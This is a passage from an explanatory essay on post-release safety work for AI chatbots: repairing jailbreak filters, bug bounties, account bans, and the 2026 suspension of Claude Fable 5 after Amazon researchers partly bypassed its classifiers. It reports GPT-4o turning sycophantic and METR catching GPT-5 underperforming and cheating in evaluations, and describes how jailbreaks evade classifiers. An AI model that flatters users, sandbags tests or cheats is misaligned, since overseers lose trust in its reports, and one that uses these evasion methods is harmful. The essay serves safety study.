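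Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting its automated tests and user trial over its employees' judgement. That is easier to see in hindsight, since experienced testers probably feel vaguely uneasy about many releases that turn out well, and OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers have been wrong. Their comments would have been more useful as a reason to investigate further, for example by writing a quick test for flattery, than as a vote for or against release. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said it would block releases over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

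### Less time to test

Testers need time to follow up a vague worry, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to assess its latest models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4 had gone through six months of tests, whereas testers of the newer o3 had days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a tester who thought the company should have become more cautious as its models improved.

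According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI replied that automation had sped up its tests and that the versions it tested were nearly identical to those it released. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) carries a statement by Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's work on safety systems, defending its balance between speed and thoroughness.

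Computers can run benchmarks and replayed conversations overnight, but automation helps less when testers have to learn a system's weaknesses by trial and error. When Cunningham, Wei and colleagues had testers attack the older classifier design, the four jailbreaks that worked on every question took an average of 27 hours to find. The only such jailbreak for the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Hiring more testers may not shorten the search, because ten people who each spend ten hours learning the system won't necessarily find what one person finds in 100.

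Whether "nearly identical" is reassuring depends on what changed. Two weeks after the newspaper's report, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, which combined several adjustments that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

Outside testers have documented some of the time limits. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, received an earlier version of GPT-4.5 a week before OpenAI released the model. It also described its evaluation of o3 as relatively short and expected that more effort would reveal greater abilities, according to Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, a summary of a TechCrunch article. METR added that it didn't consider pre-release tests of a model's abilities sufficient by themselves. All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time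 for O3 AI Model* notes that TechCrunch later corrected its article because METR hadn't meant that it had less time for o3 than for the earlier o1. METR's remarks therefore don't show that testing periods were getting shorter.

A few months later, METR was more positive. Its *Progress Report* (2025) calls the pre-release evaluation of GPT-5 a "big step forward" and attributes much of the improvement to information from OpenAI. With access to the model's reasoning, METR could check whether GPT-5 was deliberately underperforming, and it caught the model cheating in many cases. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results might be misleading. Better access can make up for some lost time when testers are measuring what a model can do, but it doesn't reduce the 100 hours a red-teamer may need to find a way past a filter.

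## Finding and repairing failures after release

No pre-release test can include attacks that nobody has invented yet, so companies keep testing after release and repair what they find. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a July report on that model family's tests and safeguards, describes starting conservatively and using lessons from real use to improve the safeguards.

Relying on repairs after release is defensible if the company can see failures, reverse or limit their effects, and fix them before they do much harm. The library chatbot meets these conditions because readers who learn an ending too early will complain, a librarian can change the filter that afternoon, and the only harm is a spoiled ending. A filter meant to block weapon instructions doesn't meet them, because a person who gets the instructions has no reason to report the failure and the company can't take the instructions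 back.

### From a complaint to a new filter

Suppose readers discover that the library's chatbot will reveal any ending if they ask for it as a bedtime story. A full repair has eight steps:

1. The library detects the problem, from a complaint or a run of odd requests.
2. A librarian reproduces it on a test copy, which may take several attempts because replies vary.
3. She judges how serious it is, for example by checking whether the trick works for one novel or for all of them.
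4. She has a language model write hundreds of variants, along with harmless requests for bedtime stories.
5. She retrains the classifier on these examples or, if she is in a hurry, adds a simple blocking rule.
6. She runs the new filter on live traffic without letting it block anything, and counts its false alarms.
7. She switches it on.
8. She watches for the next disguise, such as a puppet show.

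*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a largely automated version of this cycle at Sangfor, a Chinese security company that sells a safety filter to other businesses. Customers report some failures, and staff collect new jailbreaks from security forums and research papers. Software also looks for unfamiliar subjects by measuring how much each conversation differs in meaning from the ten most similar training examples. It groups the most unusual conversations and alerts staff when a group has at least 30 members. This can reveal harmful requests that use ordinary wording, but only after a new kind of harm has appeared at least 30 times.

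Once staff confirm a threat, language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. The system keeps every example that the current filter gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, plus some of the easy ones, and trains a new filter on them. It deploys the new filter only if its F1 score on the new threat is at least 95 and its score on each earlier threat has fallen by no more than five points.

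Repairing a failure with the system takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did the work by hand. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a less widely used language, because the models that wrote the training examples were weak in that language. It handles only single requests and one-turn exchanges, so it can't repair failures that develop over a long conversation.

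The repaired filter caught 99% of harmful gambling requests, up from 43%, and wrongly blocked 1.5% of harmless ones, down from 18%. For role-play jailbreaks, the old filter caught 97% of the harmful requests but blocked 67% of the harmless ones. The repair cut wrongful blocks to 1.7%. These rates come from Sangfor's own test sets for each threat, so they don't show how often the filter wrongly blocks ordinary conversations.

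Failures that go undetected may not be repaired. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that retrains on unfamiliar prompts, and its median F1 score on familiar prompts was still 85% after these updates. But when Ming and colleagues compared it with their own system, it never adapted to two kinds of misinformation because the requests looked like ordinary text.

Repairing one jailbreak may also leave similar ones working. Before GPT-5.6's release, OpenAI found a universal jailbreak that succeeded on 10% of hacking tasks, and its repairs reduced that to zero. But the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its own tests, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retested old jailbreaks and found no material regressions, but its searches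 for new methods found more jailbreaks that it then had to address.

### Counting the harm before a repair

A simple formula estimates how many attacks succeed before the repair:

successful attacks = attempts per day × success rate × days until repair

If people make 2,000 attempts a day, 5% succeed and the repair takes ten days, 1,000 attacks will succeed before the repair is finished. Halving either the success rate to 2.5% or the repair time to five days reduces the total to 500. A company that can't halve the success rate may still be able to halve the repair time, for instance by having staff on call at weekends.

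The time until repair includes the time before anyone notices the weakness. If a weakness goes unnoticed for 30 days and staff then need 65 hours to repair it (the midpoint of Sangfor's old range), cutting the repair to 16 hours would reduce the total exposure by only about 6%. Sangfor's faster repairs therefore help most when the company learns of a threat early.

Fast repair matters more if a jailbreak is spreading. If attempts start at 100 on the first day and double daily, a 5% success rate produces about 5,100 successes in ten days. Halving the success rate still leaves about 2,600, but blocking the jailbreak completely after five days leaves 155.

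The formula also treats all successful attacks as equally harmful and doesn't account for harm that takes only one success. Suppose it predicts four successful attacks, any one of which would be enough to cause terrible harm. Halving the repair time reduces the expected number to two, but if attacks succeed independently, the chance of at least one success falls only from 98% to 86%. To reduce that chance to 1%, a company that currently takes ten days to repair a failure would have to do it in about 36 minutes.

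OpenAI hypothesises that someone planning a biological attack would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. If so, fixing the filter or banning the user partway through could still stop the attack. The same measures could come too late to prevent self-harm, because a single reply may be enough to contribute to it.

### Learning from one example

Repairs can start sooner if a filter needs only a few examples of a new attack. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this on three chat models guarded by the same input classifier. For each of six jailbreak strategies, they started with as few as one successful example. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at other harmful requests, and the researchers retrained the classifier on these imitations and harmless queries.

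New attacks using the same strategies then succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and altered versions less than 1/15 as often. For example, a classifier trained on requests in a Caesar cipher or ASCII code had to recognise requests in Morse code. Most of the benefit depended on the imitations. Across both kinds of attack, the average success rate was 12% when the classifier trained only on the original examples and about 1.3% when it trained with the full set of imitations. A simpler repair, in which a language model wrote text patterns to block, also worked well on the original strategies but lost much more of its effect on the altered ones than the classifier did.

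Peng and colleagues chose the altered attacks themselves, so the test did not include attackers who studied the retrained classifier's refusals and designed ways around them. The classifier refused few additional harmless queries, but they acknowledge that using WildChat for both training and testing probably helped.

*Rapid Response* examines one repair at a single point in time, whereas *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) follows a detector through ten months of changing attacks. Its dataset combines 3,900 jailbreaks with 19,650 harmless queries from 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data and not updated afterward missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

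Retraining a jailbreak detector every week on its own classifications, without new human labels, reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to recognise most of the new ones and learn from them.

Self-training can't help a detector catch an attack it doesn't recognise at all. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second system that separates the suspected trick from the harmful question, attaches it to other harmful questions, and checks whether a model answers them. It missed 4.1% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-alarm rate, more than the retrained detector, but it found some new attacks the detector had missed. The study assumed that attackers weren't trying to get around the detector, so its results may be too optimistic for a public chatbot.

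People still have to look for new attacks. From their experience with Anthropic's classifiers, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues warn that if developers rely only on artificial benchmarks, their filter can fit those cases too closely. They recommend regular red-teaming by people.

### Paying people to report jailbreaks

A bug bounty pays outsiders who report a weakness, ideally before anyone uses it to do harm. After GPT-5 was public, OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to find one prompt that would get the model to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* later offered $25,000 for the first prompt to get answers to five biology questions. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the programme permanent, though still private.

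Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* concerned classifiers that it hadn't yet deployed, while its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* covers systems already in use. Anthropic also uses the second programme to check whether its monitoring detects the attacks. It separately accepts reports of jailbreaks that get hacking help from Claude Fable 5.

Participants in OpenAI's biology programme sign a non-disclosure agreement, which for GPT-5.5 covered every prompt, reply and finding. Secrecy keeps a working jailbreak from spreading while the company fixes the weakness, but it prevents participants from telling outsiders how many weaknesses they found or whether the fixes worked. These bounties also focus on universal jailbreaks for a few severe dangers, so a researcher who found that the chatbot responds badly to people with mania would need another way to report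 it.

### Reviewing accounts and banning users

Some misuse is visible only across several conversations. A person could ask for one harmless-looking piece of a cyberattack on Monday and another on Thursday. OpenAI has automated systems that look for such patterns. If an account exceeds a risk threshold, the company may review it more closely, first using software and sometimes then having an employee look at it. It can then add monitoring, apply stricter filters, remove access to certain capabilities, or suspend or ban the account.

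To restrict one person without restricting a whole product, OpenAI needs to know which requests come from that person. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier for each of their users. But OpenAI acknowledges that attackers can split their work across accounts and products.

The monitoring also misses some dangerous exchanges. On deliberately difficult test cases, the filters for GPT-5.6 flagged 94.8% of dangerous biology exchanges and 80.6% of dangerous cybersecurity ones. An attacker whose requests all go unflagged may never reach the threshold for an account review.

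Account bans often come after the harm they are meant to prevent. According to The Decoder, OpenAI suspended the accounts of hundreds of ChatGPT users who had asked about poisons and biological weapons, but it didn't tell the authorities; US law didn't require it to. Experts who later read some of the conversations reportedly found parts of the information dangerously accurate, Digital Trends writes. One user who received detailed instructions for making the poison ricin also mentioned killing their parents, according to Mediafax's Romanian summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting.

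Mediafax adds that it was unclear whether people sending such requests to the major chatbots wanted weapons or were testing the products. Either way, a ban would have stopped that account from getting more help, but it couldn't remove the instructions from anyone's computer. Banned users can also open another account or try another chatbot. In GAO's covert tests, investigators got harmful information even though some accounts were suspended.

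### Giving some users more access

A company can also limit who has access to the most dangerous capabilities while it looks for failures. OpenAI planned to give access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities first to a group of testers and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It has a similar programme for biology, open to organisations that pass checks on their identity and the purpose of their work.

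Vetting can greatly expand what users can do. In OpenAI's tests on tasks that involved writing a demonstration attack, Astra completed 2.4% under the ordinary safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. Security researchers often need such demonstrations to prove that a flaw is real. Without a separate programme, OpenAI would have to refuse nearly all these requests or give everybody the same help.

Limiting access to vetted users reduces the number of attempts in the exposure formula, but it also makes some failures harder to find. Approved researchers are less likely than the public to attack the safeguards, so few failures in the first month are weak evidence of what will happen after a wider release. A criminal who takes over an approved account gets its extra access, which is why OpenAI requires stronger account security from individual members of its cyber programme.

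### What repairs cost other users

A company can compare a person's conversations from different weeks only if it keeps some record of them, and an employee who investigates an account flagged as suspicious may read things the user thought were private. Since most flags can be false alarms, many of these users may be innocent.

Keeping less data protects privacy but makes repairs harder. OpenAI has promised some customers that it won't retain their data, and it can't always give them a detailed explanation when its monitoring stops a conversation. By contrast, Sangfor's researchers published test sets built largely from live customer traffic. This lets others check their filter, but it also puts customers' requests in a public dataset.

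Repairs can also block more legitimate work. GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards stop about ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those for earlier models, but OpenAI admits that they can inconvenience harmless users. Users can retry blocked requests on a less capable model. Astra's additional training had a similar but smaller drawback. On difficult biology tests without the wrapper, unsafe replies to the most serious requests fell from 5.7% to 0.2%, while unnecessary refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.1% to 2.2%.

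Even if each repair causes only a few more false alarms, they can add up. At Sangfor's pace, a company would make about 90 repairs a year. If each one wrongly blocked just 1 more conversation in 100,000, a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would have 90,000 more false alarms a day by the end of the year. Retraining on old and new examples together may prevent this build-up. Over six rounds of repairs, Sangfor's filter improved on most of six general safety benchmarks and lost almost nothing on the others.

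### Whether users agreed to be testers

Critics object that releasing a product to find its failures turns users into test subjects without their consent. Volunteers in a medical trial learn the risks and can refuse to take part, but someone who opens a chatbot for help with a letter probably doesn't know that the company is still looking for serious weaknesses in it. A person whose face appears in a fake intimate image may never have used the chatbot, so the company could not have obtained their consent through a notice in the app.

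Developers can reply that no closed test reproduces public use. Recruited testers don't behave like a billion users, and a company that waited another year would still face new attacks on the first day of release. OpenAI's tests before the GPT-4o update missed the sycophancy that became obvious within days. Users would also be worse off if a company didn't want to learn from them and so left known weaknesses in place.

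This reply justifies learning from public use, but not skipping tests the company could have run first or exposing all users at once. A company can start with volunteers, keep the old version ready and delay features whose failures it couldn't repair in time. It can also publish how long each serious failure went unnoticed and how long it took to repair, which would give users some basis for deciding whether to take part.

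## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with unusually strict safety filters, and researchers at Amazon partly bypassed them within days. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic took the model offline for everyone for almost three weeks. People who had seen the evidence disagreed about whether the filters had failed. Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake.

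### The release and the first claims

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software.

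Fable 5 was meant for the public, so its wrapper included classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. When a classifier flagged a request, the wrapper sent it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user. This happened in less than 5% of sessions, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026).

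Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes "thousands of hours" of red-teaming by government bodies, private organisations and its own staff, none of whom found a universal jailbreak. However, Anthropic had acknowledged at launch that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic also expected people to find narrow jailbreaks. To catch attacks the classifiers missed, it began keeping all Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, which it says had "real costs" with customers.

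Soon after the release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 and posted screenshots of answers on subjects including cybersecurity and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic disputed the claim, saying that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic also said that Pliny had used prompts to overcome the model's own refusals, which doesn't switch off the separate classifiers.

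Anthropic is right that bypassing the model's training doesn't mean bypassing the safeguards around it, but outsiders can't easily check which of the two failed here. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) took the opposite view from Anthropic, that the restriction on cyberattacks had been bypassed.

*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) provided better evidence. It tested four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests, and a panel of three judge models checked every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Disguising requests in a fixed way almost never worked, and most successful attacks kept adjusting to the model's replies.

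### What Amazon's researchers found

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and was an early member of Project Glasswing. Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 in the week of the release and found a way to make it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Amazon hasn't published the report. The fullest outside description is by Katie Moussouris, a specialist in how companies handle reports of software vulnerabilities, who read it at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted some. Fable 5 refused their first, direct request but cooperated with a later one, and the researchers did several further steps by hand.

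Moussouris doesn't consider this a bypass, because the researchers were asking for the kind of help that people who defend software need every day. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her, according to an excerpt on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026). But Anthropic chose her to read the report, and she has campaigned for years against export controls that hinder defensive work. She thought she was the only outside expert who had read the report, so her account is useful, but nobody independent has confirmed it.

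Anthropic's main argument in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration.

If these results are right, an attacker would have gained nothing from using Fable 5 on those particular vulnerabilities. The results are weaker evidence about what the technique could do elsewhere, because Amazon's code may have been too easy a test to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. Some of its vulnerabilities were already public. The important test would be to use the technique on code with flaws that only a model of Fable 5's strength can find. Neither Anthropic nor Moussouris reports such a test, although Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique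 to Mythos-class models.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the problem. Its sources say the government heard about it almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Other accounts make it sound less accidental. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) notes that a source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials. Amazon says only that governments often ask for its advice on security and that it doesn't share the details.

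The two sides also describe the next day differently. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a national security threat, and was given no further details. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused.

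At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a directive that barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. They were offline by about 10 p.m.

The directive didn't explain the security concern in detail. Herrera and Nolan report that officials maintained the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. One official told Axios that the government was less worried about other companies' models because none had reached the level of Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said the government would not have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

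Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the technique. If true, this would greatly strengthen the government's case, but Semafor didn't know what evidence there was. Anthropic said officials hadn't raised Chinese access with the company. Fable 5 had been public for less than four days, so Anthropic's 30-day records should cover the whole period and could help test the claim.

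Anthropic and the government had already fallen out over military use of the company's models, and the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5's release, according to The Washington Post. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* adds that Anthropic had released the model before a new federal review process was in place. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the military dispute. Still, given the earlier distrust, the severity of the government's response is a poor measure of how serious the bypass was.

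### The safety margin

Anthropic's defence depends on what it calls a safety margin. It had set Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that somebody who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous.

Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, and dangerous ones score at least 0.8. If it blocks requests that score above 0.7, a disguise that lowers a request's score by 0.15 can get a dangerous request through by reducing its score from 0.8 to 0.65. If the threshold is 0.3, that request is still blocked. The disguise can get a request that scored 0.4 through, but that request is probably harmless. To get a dangerous request through, the attacker now needs a disguise that lowers the score by more than 0.5.

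This reasoning assumes that a disguise lowers every score by about the same amount. A cleverer disguise might make a dangerous request look like a cooking question and lower its score from 0.9 to 0.1, and then the margin wouldn't help. Anthropic therefore distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which reach only the margin or slightly beyond it, from narrow harmful ones and universal ones. It classified every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June as minor.

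The lower threshold makes the wrapper block every harmless request that scores between 0.3 and 0.7. Sending those requests to Opus 4.8 makes this less disruptive, since the user gets a weaker model's answer instead of a refusal. Anthropic could therefore use a much wider margin than would be practical if each false alarm ended the conversation.

Whether Amazon's technique stayed within the margin depends partly on how Anthropic classifies requests. In a later post on its cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorts them into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Dual-use requests are those that both attackers and defenders have reasons to make. Finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find is low-risk, and the margin covers many requests of that kind. Developing exploits is high-risk, and Anthropic says it blocks requests to generate them automatically.

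The single demonstration in Amazon's report is awkward for Anthropic, because code that shows how to exploit a vulnerability sounds more like the high-risk category. Anthropic calls all the behaviour in the report routine defensive work. Moussouris's description partly supports this, since she says the scripts tested whether a repair had worked, which a programmer can reasonably want to know. But the same code could count as a test or as an exploit, so the claim that only the margin was breached rests on judgement as well as measurement.

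These categories are also hard to apply. Finding a flaw is low-risk if other models could find it and high-risk if they couldn't, but an input classifier has to classify the request before anyone knows what flaws the code contains. An output classifier has access to the flaw Fable 5 found, but still has to estimate whether another model would have found it. This uncertainty justifies a wide margin, although many programmers' requests about ordinary bugs will fall within it.

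### The repair and the return

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon to train a new classifier. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that still get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new one.

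When the new classifier blocks a request, the request goes to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration, so for the code in Amazon's report, the repair may mainly have changed which model helps the user, not whether the user gets help. That makes sense if the aim is to keep people from using Fable 5's special abilities, but the repair did little about the vulnerabilities in the report if those were themselves the danger.

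Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though it doesn't say how many more. If it wrongly flagged, say, one extra coding request in 100, a programmer who sends 50 requests a day would get the weaker model one extra time every two days. That would be a mild nuisance for most people, but it would matter more in a long task, where one weak step can spoil later ones.

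Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. The 99% figure suggests she was wrong about the fix, at least for the exact technique, but she was closer about the effect on defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that the false alarms hinder the people who repair software, most of whom will never qualify for Mythos 5, while attackers can switch to foreign or open models. Her argument is strongest for vulnerabilities that those models can also find. For vulnerabilities that only Fable 5 could find, attackers have no equally good alternative, so the delay to defenders may be worth accepting.

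Amy Herzog, the security chief of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, gave the company's public position. AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* says that Amazon's red team helped Anthropic improve the safeguards, which are meant above all to keep adversaries from doing "deep vulnerability research". Herzog believes the new version gives adversaries no significant new abilities. She doesn't say whether the old version did, which is what Anthropic and the government disagreed about.

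The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June, it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but its letter did not mention any change for Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

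His announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, refers to the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. The word "now" leaves open whether he thought Anthropic had reduced a real risk or his department had changed its mind about the original risk. The department's order had treated the old safeguards as inadequate, but according to Anthropic, researchers at the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

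### Narrowing the biology classifier

Anthropic later loosened its restrictions on biology, by contrast. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including ones about lab results and symptoms, because it didn't yet have a classifier precise enough to separate them from dangerous research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower classifier on 7 August. In the company's tests, it sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model.

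Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, or written rules, to describe harmless uses in much more detail, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, which by then was Opus 5, so professional biologists gained much less than people asking about their health.

If the new classifier is right about the requests it now allows, about 17 in every 20 that the old one diverted were false alarms, which shows how many harmless requests a wide safety margin can catch. The change seems to have come from a better classifier, and not only from a higher threshold. But Anthropic says only that the new classifier would still "generally" react to harmful and dual-use research. Without miss rates for the old and new versions, nobody outside the company can tell whether the 85% improvement reduced safety.

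### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic concluded from the dispute that companies and governments needed a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (for information only) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak's score is the sum of its ratings on four criteria. The last column below is a rough attempt to apply these criteria to Amazon's technique.

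| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Taking attackers further beyond the tools they already have | Zero, if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right |
| Breadth | Working on more targets and kinds of attack | Above zero, since it revealed several vulnerabilities |
| Ease of weaponization | Needing less effort to turn into an attack | Reduced by the manual steps Moussouris describes |
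| Discoverability | Being easier for attackers to obtain | High now, since the press has described it |

If a jailbreak scores zero on the first criterion, capability gain, it is rated CJS-0 and the other three criteria are not scored. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a vulnerability from 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone knew of it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the vulnerability.

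This seems sensible, since common knowledge shouldn't be treated as an emergency. But Amazon's technique would probably get the lowest rating based on comparisons that Anthropic ran itself. A single example of the technique finding something that other models couldn't would restart the scoring, so the result could depend heavily on how hard the tester looked. Under the draft, assessors can raise a rating for reasons the formula doesn't cover, but they can't lower it.

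Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees with Anthropic that the bypass was minor at most, though it says it knows few of the details. It is more wary of one company writing an entire industry's definitions. The scale would be more convincing if someone other than the model's developer did the scoring. Anthropic has invited criticism of the draft and opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also planned a team to watch for such reports around the clock.

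### Whether the wrapper failed

Amazon's researchers seem to have found a jailbreak. Fable 5 refused their direct request but then helped them with much the same thing, and Anthropic later trained a classifier to stop it. If the help was harmless, though, the safeguards didn't miss a harmful request. In Moussouris's view, the first refusal was a false alarm, which the model corrected by helping.

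Anthropic judges its wrapper by whether attackers gain dangerous abilities they couldn't get elsewhere. No published evidence shows that they did, so the wrapper met that standard. The government seems to have acted because the wrapper was bypassed, regardless of what attackers gained. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current models. Every wrapper on the market fails that requirement, and Anthropic warned that applying it to everyone would "halt all new model deployments".

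A more reasonable version of the government's position is that officials had to decide quickly about a model whose maker had spent months describing its hacking skills as exceptional. They knew of one flaw but couldn't know its extent, and a pause of a few days would have given everyone time to find out. This would justify asking Anthropic to suspend the model while experts tested the technique on harder targets, but it is a weaker justification for a pause of almost three weeks under a letter that didn't specify the concern.

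The case best fits the premise about adaptive opponents, since the researchers succeeded only after a refusal led them to change their request. It also gives some support to the premise about unforeseen users, because much of the red-teaming looked for universal jailbreaks, while the requests that worked resembled routine programming work. But Anthropic may well have known that such requests could get through and accepted the risk, so this isn't clear evidence that its testers overlooked them.

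The case is weak evidence that the volume of public use makes filters fail. Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, but professional researchers at Amazon, a partner company, found the technique, and they could have found it in a private test before the release. If Anthropic had given them another week with the finished wrapper, the public might never have heard of the technique.

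An order about foreign nationals also cut off Americans' access to Fable 5 because the live service had no way to tell which users were foreign. No one has reported that a filter timed out or lost its settings.
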